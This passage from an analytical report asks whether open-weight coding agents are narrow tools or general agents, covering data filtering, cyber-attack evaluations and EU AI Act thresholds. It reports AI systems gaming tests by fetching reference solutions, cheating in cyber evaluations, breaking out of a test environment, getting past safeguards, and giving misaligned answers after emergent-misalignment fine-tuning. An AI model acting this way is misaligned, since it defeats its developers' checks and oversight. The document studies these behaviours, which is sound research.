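Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Recovering the lost ability took 13 times as many tokens as it did after a standard unlearning method was applied to a finished model. But larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining,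 which suggests that filtering may hold up less well in models far larger than 1.8 billion parameters.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to go beyond filtering by actively training a model to be bad at medicine. Training normally adjusts the weights to make a model's predictions better. Every 50 steps, they added one step that made its predictions of medical documents worse. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model with about a billion parameters needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one:

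| Protection | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

With suppression, recovery took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. That is still very little text, equal to about 420 papers of 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

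These figures are not directly comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, because the two teams used different tests, models and filters. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and a model can get better at this partly by picking up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialist questions that require particular facts. The evidence supports the claim that the effects of filtering last longer than those of removing knowledge after training, but it doesn't support a general figure for how long they last.

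All these experiments removed knowledge of a subject, but most office work outside software depends on knowledge that the user can supply. For example, an airline would give its agent the cancellation policy along with the task. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passage, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

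The ability to act would be much harder to filter out, because a coding agent needs it. The skills that let a model search a repository, run a command and respond to an error also let it search a company's accounts and change a record. None of these experiments tested a way to keep a model good at coding work but bad at work like handling accounts.

Filtering also has to happen during pretraining, which many developers of coding models don't do themselves. Ornith AI's first models, for instance, inherited whatever Google and Alibaba had chosen to include in the pretraining data. Poolside could filter its own pretraining data, but it would have to choose which subjects to remove before it knew what its customers might need.

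## Do hazards come with the coding skill?

A model that can repair software can often also help attack it, although published evaluations don't show how much of that ability comes from coding training. Reinforcement learning on code can also teach a model to game the tests that grade it. There is little sign that ordinary coding training makes a model malicious in other areas, but researchers have produced that effect by training models on deliberately flawed code.

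### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

A security flaw is a bug that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner wouldn't allow, such as reveal private files. Fixing one starts like any other bug fix, with finding the faulty code and reproducing the failure, and an attacker needs those steps too. The attacker then has to turn the failure into useful access and perhaps move on to other machines, which fixing the flaw doesn't require.

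Even a security fix can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight general model that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in August 2026. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 in computing.

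According to KrASIA, Z.ai's launch post presented GLM-5.3 as a model for "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". "Emergent" suggests that the model gained its security skill without being trained specifically for it, but a slogan is weak evidence of that.

### What government testers found

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on cyber skill, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

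AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each covering a specific security skill, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The headline range therefore understates how far V4-Pro trails the frontier on long attacks.

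AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked security knowledge or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters because training on long software tasks might well help with planning but would do less for security knowledge. AISI also warns that it tested only cyber skill, so readers can't infer anything about other capabilities from its results. An open model four months behind in security could be much further behind, or closer, in biology or persuasion.

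In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judges the model's cyber skill to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, but rates its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored far below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test, so two models can have similar cyber skill even when one is much weaker at programming.

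Across a wider range of models, the two skills do rise together. The table combines the GLM-5.2 results with those from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. In the software test, a model must rewrite command-line programs in another language. The security test consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | Software (PortBench) | Security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Science (FrontierScience) |
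|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41% | 32% | 74% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 39% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 74% |
| Opus 4.6 | 60% | 46% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 71% | 79% |
| Mythos Preview | 80% | 66% | 83% |

The models that are best at coding are also the best at security, but the three strongest models also lead in science. Developers have been improving all these skills at once, so the table can't show that better coding raised the security scores.

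All seven models in the table are general ones. Comparing a coding-agent variant with its general counterpart would be more informative. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* comes closest to this, but its security tests of the coding variant don't include the general counterpart, Qwen3-Next.

Qwen3-Coder-Next's security results are very uneven. It was about as good as Opus 4.5 at repairing insecure code without a hint that security mattered (76.4 against 75.2), and well ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Its training included this kind of repair, and most of the test comes from flaws in Alibaba's own software. On a separate test of writing code that is both correct and secure, it scored 56%, against 75% for Opus 4.5.

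Qwen3-Coder-Next was much worse at recognising flaws. One test presents pairs of nearly identical functions, only one of which is vulnerable. The model labelled both functions correctly in 0.88% of pairs, while random guessing would get about 25%. In 94% of pairs it gave both functions the same label. The Qwen team treats 0.88% as the best result of the five models it tested, but the measure counts correct answers, so 0.88% is the worst. The model also did poorly at threat analysis, such as working out which group was behind an attack, where it scored 8% against 29% for Opus 4.5.

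A good coding agent can therefore be a weak security analyst. This may change, because the Qwen team says it wants to explore vulnerability exploitation and hacking competitions for future models. If it does, those models will learn offensive skills directly, rather than as a by-product of learning to program.

### The gap since July

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's general model Kimi K3 shortly after its release in July. On the simulated company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and its designers had planted a route through the network.

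In a test of turning known flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 made progress on many tasks but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it in about half of the 41 tasks. This fits the earlier comparison of repair and attack, since open models do best on the early stages, where the work most resembles debugging.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it first among open models on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

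The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra in spring 2027, but AISI is uncertain how large the gap will be.

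### The defensive case for open models

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do, and open weights give them some practical advantages. A company can run the model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send an outside provider a list of its unfixed weaknesses. It can also adapt the model to its own software, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model once the company relies on it.

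Open models are also cheap. The testing company Vals had several models attack two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a report in WIRED. DeepSeek's model achieved 73% of the objectives at $2–3 per attempt, while OpenAI's restricted model achieved 81% at $17–46. Vals's chief executive argues that low prices also help companies test their own systems, since a security team can afford to repeat such tests after every change.

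Access is the other part of the argument. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A small firm or a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may not get into such a programme, and an open model may be the best model they can get.

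The weakness in this case is timing. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it, and the Firefox experiment shows that an attacker can use the time in between. Open models therefore help most where the defender can update quickly, and less where old software stays in use for years.

Safeguards do little to separate the two uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that required it to build an attack from a known flaw. Such a task probably closely resembles ordinary programming with a test at the end. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this finding, but CAISI points out that anyone who hosts open weights can remove the refusals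 altogether.

Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but very little for organisations that take months to install updates.

### Gaming the verifier

While the Qwen team was training a software engineering agent with reinforcement learning, the agent learned to obtain the reference solutions to its tasks instead of solving the tasks itself. The copied solutions passed the tests, so they earned the reward.

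The team had already closed the known shortcuts, but the agent found others as it became more capable. It changed its methods while consistently seeking reward. In that sense, it pursued the goal of passing the tests, which differed from what the team wanted. Unlike an ordinary tool, it looked for ways around the people who built it.

This doesn't show that the model has aims of its own outside a task, because training would reinforce the shortcut whether or not the model represents it as cheating. It also doesn't show that the released model looks for shortcuts in normal use, where there is usually no reference solution to find. A comparable failure in normal use would be changing a test so that faulty code passes, as the untrained model did in Surge AI's experiment with office tasks.

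The remedy was also imperfect. An agent needs the internet to install software and read documentation, so the Qwen team couldn't disconnect it. Instead, the team blocked a class of suspicious requests, and it says that manual checks of the trajectories showed the behaviour was effectively gone. But people can only find the shortcuts they recognise, and the earlier precautions had also seemed sufficient at first.

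General models do this too, so merging coding with other skills evidently doesn't prevent the problem. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated to reach correct answers and broke instructions in tests of its cyber skill, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

### When flawed code changes behaviour elsewhere

A model can also carry bad behaviour from code into ordinary conversation, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no malicious statements and discussed only code.

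They then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers. After this fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

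Three comparisons help identify the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough.
- In another version, the assistant's insecure code stayed the same but the user asked for it for a security class. The effect largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the flaws.
- A model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved differently. It was more willing to help with them, but less likely to volunteer hostile answers to innocent questions.

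The open-weight model with the clearest effect was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the completion-era coding model that Xie and colleagues later trained in Hybrid-Gym. It gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5% of the time, much less often than GPT-4o. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 6% and found that about a third of the model's answers were incoherent, so some of the damage was a general loss of quality.

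Turner and colleagues also got a much stronger effect without any code, by fine-tuning general Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and almost all answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Insecure code is therefore one of several causes, and a fairly weak one for open models.

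One explanation is that the model learns a character along with the task. Someone who secretly gives bad code to a person who trusts them is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model has learned from pretraining what such people say. OpenAI researchers found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters in the training text. Strengthening this pattern made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

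The most important difference between ordinary coding training and Betley and colleagues' experiment is that developers normally want code that works, whereas the experiment trained a model on deliberately insecure code. The Qwen team also filtered some of its fine-tuning answers for security. Public repositories contain plenty of insecure code, but most of it is accidental and mixed with a great deal of sound code. Betley and colleagues' secure-code model is therefore a better guide to the effects of normal training than their insecure-code model.

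Verifier gaming may be an exception, because there a model can learn to deceive from real coding tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments where those methods worked. After learning to cheat, the model also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users in other tests. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider effect, although it still cheated. This resembles the result with the security class.

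Anthropic's researchers made cheating unusually likely by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable environments. The Qwen team instead blocked the shortcuts it found. But its report includes no test for wider misbehaviour, so we can't tell from it whether the period of cheating had a lasting effect on the released model.

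## Is a coding agent a narrow tool or a general agent?

"Narrow tool" and "general agent" each combine two properties. "Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system can do, while "tool" and "agent" describe whether a person or the system takes the action. The other two combinations also exist. A program that bids in online auctions is a narrow agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool.

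Two cases make the rival definitions easier to compare. In the first, a programmer accepts or deletes each suggestion from a completion model in a code editor. In the second, a programmer asks Qwen3-Coder-Next, running in a terminal harness, to fix a failing test. The model then runs commands in a container, without approval for each one, until it submits a patch.

### Who carries out the action?

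Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tool AI from agent AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out (quoted in *Tools versus agents*). Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which he described as better than himself at planning routes (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*). It shows the best route it has found, and the driver can ignore it.

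By this definition, the completion model is a tool because the code doesn't change until the programmer accepts a suggestion. It explains less than Karnofsky wanted, since it usually shows one suggestion without reasons. Qwen3-Coder-Next is an agent because the harness runs each command as soon as the model writes it.

Karnofsky thought people could easily run almost any software as a tool. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, gave its own answers on television, but it could instead have displayed its best answers with a score for each. Coding harnesses have a similar setting that requires a person to approve every command.

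That setting is less practical for a coding agent than for a quiz machine. Google Maps can plan a whole route before anyone drives, but a coding agent has to act, by reading files and running tests, to find out what is wrong. An attempt can take more than a hundred turns, and few people would read that many requests for approval carefully.

A better arrangement is to let the model act freely on a copy of the project in a container, then have a person read the finished patch and decide whether to merge it. The system acts as an agent inside the container but only proposes a change to the real project, as a tool would. This works only if the model can't affect anything outside the container, and many harnesses give it internet access so that it can install software.

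### Can an agent be a bounded service?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each built to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his main example, translation, a system benefits from knowing history, psychology and chemistry, but its job ends when it has translated the text, so broad knowledge doesn't by itself give a system a broad range of action.

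The completion model fits this description easily, and Qwen3-Coder-Next can fit it too. The model receives a bug report and delivers a patch, the harness limits the time and number of turns, and the next job starts afresh. Its good scores in mathematics don't rule this out, just as a translator who knows chemistry can still provide a translation service. Being an agent doesn't rule it out either, because Drexler counts agents as one class of product that can provide a service.

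The comparison with translation is weaker for the system's methods, because a translator can only produce text, while a terminal agent can issue any command the machine accepts. A time limit shortens the run but doesn't restrict what the agent does during it. Drexler also values stable, single-purpose products because developers can test them extensively before release, but a user who connects open weights to a new harness creates a product the developer never tested.

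Drexler argues that optimising a system for a task narrows its focus and typically reduces the resources it uses. In his translation example, the objective rewards efficiency as well as quality. When the Qwen team trained its software specialist, it penalised length only if an attempt exceeded the maximum number of turns. The specialist's attempts grew longer, and it began looking for ways to download the original fixes. This doesn't refute Drexler, because the training put little weight on efficiency, but it does show that an agent can pursue a bounded task by methods its developers never intended.

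### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools because agents are cheaper to use and become more capable by acting.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's step takes a share $h$ of the original time, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

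$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

Suppose a programmer takes 50 minutes to fix a bug and a colleague takes ten to review the fix, so $h$ is one sixth. An agent that works ten times faster than the programmer cuts the total from 60 minutes to 15, a fourfold gain. With the review still in place, even an instantaneous agent would make the process only six times faster. As models improve, a company therefore has more to gain from dropping the review.

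The person may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The capability argument for agents is that they can choose what to examine next, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source. They can also decline to act, so in principle they can do everything a tool can and sometimes more. Software provides good evidence for this, as GPT-4 Turbo fixed far more bugs when it could search, edit and run code than when it wrote a patch in one go.

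Gwern adds the condition that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The small model Qwen3-4B got worse at mathematics when Cheng and colleagues gave it a shell, so an agent that hasn't learned this can do worse than a tool.

One reply to Gwern is that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict fixed data, and that training it to act adds comparatively little. This fairly describes many coding models, which get most of their knowledge from pretraining. But if turning a model into an agent takes only a little more training, it is also easy to do, which makes Gwern's forecast more likely to come true.

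Drexler's better reply is that competition pushes people to give machines tactical control, where speed matters. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but are less urgent, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. In software, the agent would choose the commands while people decided what to build. Most coding agents work this way today, although DeepSeek's Super-agent prototype proposes some of its own tasks.

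Gwern's prediction has held up so far for open-weight coding models, whose developers turned from code completion to agent work in 2025. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change. He argues that customers will want these agents to act, but he doesn't address how general they will be.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that training AIs to be more effective makes them more driven and more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Qwen's specialist, an open-weight coding model, behaved comparably, though each model was acting within a single assigned task.

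### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In the executive summary of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes AI systems by three properties rather than a single line between tools and agents: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

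He calls the permitted alternative "Tool AI". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he says that the least problematic systems have only one of the properties, while those with two are more widely useful but riskier and will take major efforts to manage.

Aguirre gives "advanced coding assistants" as an example of Tool AI. This clearly suits the completion model, which is neither autonomous nor general. Qwen3-Coder-Next is harder to place there under his own detailed criteria:

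- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. Qwen3-Coder-Next meets this test.
- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't deliberately trained for, and can learn new ones. Aguirre says GPT-4 qualifies. Qwen3-Coder-Next knows about as much as its general sibling across many academic subjects, so it probably qualifies too.
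- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre puts OpenAI's o3 above this line and GPT-4 below it. Qwen3-Coder-Next has an expert-level rating in programming contests, but it's unclear whether it matches experts in real repositories.

That makes two strong properties, and possibly three. Under Aguirre's proposed rules, the developer of a system with two would have to register it before training, and would need independent audits and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before deployment. A system with all three would need official approval before training. So although Aguirre gives coding assistants as an example of tools, his criteria would subject at least some coding agents to close regulation.

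Whether a completion model is autonomous in Aguirre's sense also depends on the phrase "can easily make it do so." In the Hybrid-Gym experiment, training on a few thousand trajectories turned a completion-era model into a moderately good agent. If that counts as easy, an open-weight completion model may already be autonomous, while a hosted one might not be because its users can't retrain it.

Aguirre also requires guarantees for autonomous systems. A guarantee would state how likely a particular failure is and justify that figure, as in other safety-critical fields of engineering. A benchmark score isn't such a guarantee because it measures how often a model succeeds, not how often it does damage. Aguirre adds that users can probably remove any safety measures built into a released model, and he wants strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers may publish.

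### The case for "narrow"

One argument for calling Qwen3-Coder-Next narrow is that people usually use it for one task, turning a request about a repository into a patch. Its licence and shell both allow other requests, but we classify most products by their usual use. For example, we call a van a delivery vehicle even though someone could live in it. Classifying the model this way is reasonable for a company describing its own deployment, but it doesn't help predict what strangers will do with the weights.

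People can also check a coding agent's results, which makes it easier to supervise but doesn't narrow the range of things it can do. Tests show whether the program works, and version control lets a team reverse a bad change. An agent that emails customers has no equivalent of either. However, tests cover only what their writers thought of, and a coding agent may learn to get around them. Some of its actions also don't appear in the patch. If it sends a password to another machine while investigating a bug, rejecting the patch won't undo the damage.

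A related argument relies on human review, and Gwern's economic point is the natural objection to it. A company can respond by reviewing only the changes that could do serious harm, such as those to its payment system. This costs less and keeps people in control of the important decisions, but only if someone can tell in advance which changes are important.

A coding agent can remain a general model, because its coding training builds on the broad knowledge it learned in pretraining. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, lost almost none of its general knowledge. The best evidence that coding agents are narrow is that coding training transfers weakly to other tasks. DeepSeek's search and code training didn't improve performance on customer service, and Moonshot recommends its general model over Kimi K2.7 Code for writing. But this evidence concerns only the effects of coding training, not everything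 the model can do.

### The case for "general"

A coding agent is arguably general because it can use almost any program on a computer through the shell. One objection is that it may not use those programs well. The agents that Ivanov and colleagues tested in business software broke rules and invented facts once the scenarios became difficult. These failures show that agents are unreliable, but they don't make coding agents narrow, since the agents tested ran on leading general models. If failing at hard office work made a system narrow, those models would be narrow too.

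Qwen3-Coder-Next also plans. It divides a job into steps, chooses their order and changes the plan when something fails. Sceptics correctly point out that a person still supplies the goal and that the model pursues nothing between jobs. This is a good reason not to attribute lasting aims to the model, but it doesn't make the system a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because his distinction depends on who carries out the action.

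The most important consideration for open models is that users can reuse the weights. A user can give the same weights a different harness and use them for spreadsheet work. Adaptability seems too broad a test of generality, though, because almost any large language model can be adapted to something else, so hardly any would count as narrow.

Models differ in how much work it would take to adapt them to other tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next needs only a new harness for some office work, a completion model first needs training in how to act, and a protein language model would have to be rebuilt almost from scratch. These differences are a matter of degree, but they are large enough for a regulator or a buyer to use.

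### Does the answer belong to the deployed system?

Another view is that only a complete system, not the weights alone, can be a tool or an agent. The same Qwen3-Coder-Next weights, for example, could be used in a tool in an editor and in an agent in a terminal. On this view, a company should classify the whole system, including its permissions, its network access and the person who reviews its work.

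This is the right approach for deciding whether to give an agent access to a particular repository. It also gives companies a reason to set sensible limits, because those limits change how the agent is classified.

It doesn't work as well for the decision to publish weights, because users will choose their own harnesses and there is no single deployment to examine. Whoever decides has to consider the range of systems that others could reasonably build.

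Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's *GPAI guidelines consultation* (2025), calls for a clear distinction between general-purpose models and AI systems. It bases the definition of a general-purpose model on what the model can do.

### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the developer markets the model, even if the name includes "Coder". It doesn't mention autonomy, so a chatbot without tools and a model that runs a terminal can both qualify.

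"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indication. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Code counts as text. The draft threshold was ten times lower, according to the law firm Freshfields.

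The compute criterion isn't final. A model that exceeds the threshold is exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it can still qualify if it is unusually general. The European Commission gives examples of narrow models that used $10^{24}$ operations:

- transcribing speech or reading text aloud
- increasing the resolution of an image or filling in its missing parts
- playing chess or video games
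- modelling the weather
- generating music

Code completion is quite similar to filling in the missing parts of an image, so the same reasoning might make a model narrow if it could only fill gaps in programs. But programs deal with every subject from payroll to astronomy, and many code models can also answer questions in ordinary language, so each completion model needs its own assessment. Qwen3-Coder-Next has a much weaker claim to an exemption because it repairs software, solves mathematics problems, and answers questions on law, science and history.

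The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle. Qwen3-Coder-Next and its general-purpose counterpart have the same developer and pretrained base. Read literally, this rule makes them two versions of one model, so Alibaba couldn't have the coding version classified separately as narrow.

A company that modifies the weights of another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The retraining by O'Brien and colleagues used about $10^{19}$ operations, far below a third of $10^{23}$. A firm could turn a coding model into an office agent without coming close to this limit.

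Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission waives most of the documentation for models under a free and open-source licence. Devstral 2's licence probably doesn't qualify because it has a revenue limit. Qwen3-Coder came out 11 days before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, so its provider has until August 2027 to comply. Models released after the duties took effect don't get this extra time. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

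### How much compute did Qwen3-Coder use?

The usual estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six, which is roughly how many operations each parameter needs for each token. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B activates 35 billion parameters per token and learned from 7.5 trillion tokens in pretraining:

$$C \approx 6 \times (35 \times 10^{9}) \times (7.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{24}$$

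This is about 16 times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a sixth of $10^{25}$, the level above which the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, using their total parameters. Its general rule multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which supports counting only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Counting all 480 billion of Qwen3-Coder's parameters would raise the estimate to $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and wrongly place the model in the systemic-risk class.

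The estimate leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data, some of which the Commission would count. These would have to use more than five times as much compute as pretraining to take the total past $10^{25}$.

Qwen3-Coder-Next has 3 billion active parameters, so it would cross the lower threshold after about 5.6 trillion training tokens. It very probably crossed that threshold, since its mid-training alone used trillions of tokens. It would need more than 550 trillion tokens to reach the upper threshold. A dense completion model with 7 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold after 2.4 trillion tokens.

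These figures measure the scale of training, not its breadth. A developer could train two models of the same size and design on 7.5 trillion tokens each, one using only Java programs and the other using the whole web. Both would take the same compute, but the model trained on the web could answer questions about far more subjects. The Commission's hypothetical chess model would use $10^{24}$ operations, nearly two thirds as many as Qwen3-Coder, but couldn't write text.

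A model's design can matter more than its purpose for how soon it reaches $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute. Devstral 2 is dense, so it would reach that level after about 14 trillion tokens, while Qwen3-Coder would need 48 trillion. This difference is unrelated to which model can do more kinds of work.

Compute is also a poor measure of agency. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count the compute used to train the teacher models in distillation. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, this would leave out the reinforcement learning of the software specialist, the training that most directly taught it to act over many steps. The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and may consider benchmarks in future. One advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins.

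### Tests and verdicts

| Test | What decides the answer | Completion model in an editor | Qwen3-Coder-Next in a terminal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool and agent | Who carries out the chosen action | Tool | Agent, though its patch is only a proposal if a person reviews it |
| Drexler's bounded services | Whether results, resources and time have limits | Bounded service | Bounded service, if the harness enforces the limits |
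| Gwern's forecast | Whether acting makes the system more useful | Tool that customers will want to replace | Agent that companies will want to review less |
| Aguirre's three properties | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | At most one, unless easy retraining counts | Two, possibly three |
| Deployed system | Permissions, network access and review | Narrow tool | Agent; its range depends on the harness |
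| EU general-purpose model | Whether it can competently do a wide range of tasks | Depends on the model | Very probably yes |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | More than $10^{25}$ training operations | No, at the sizes considered here | No |
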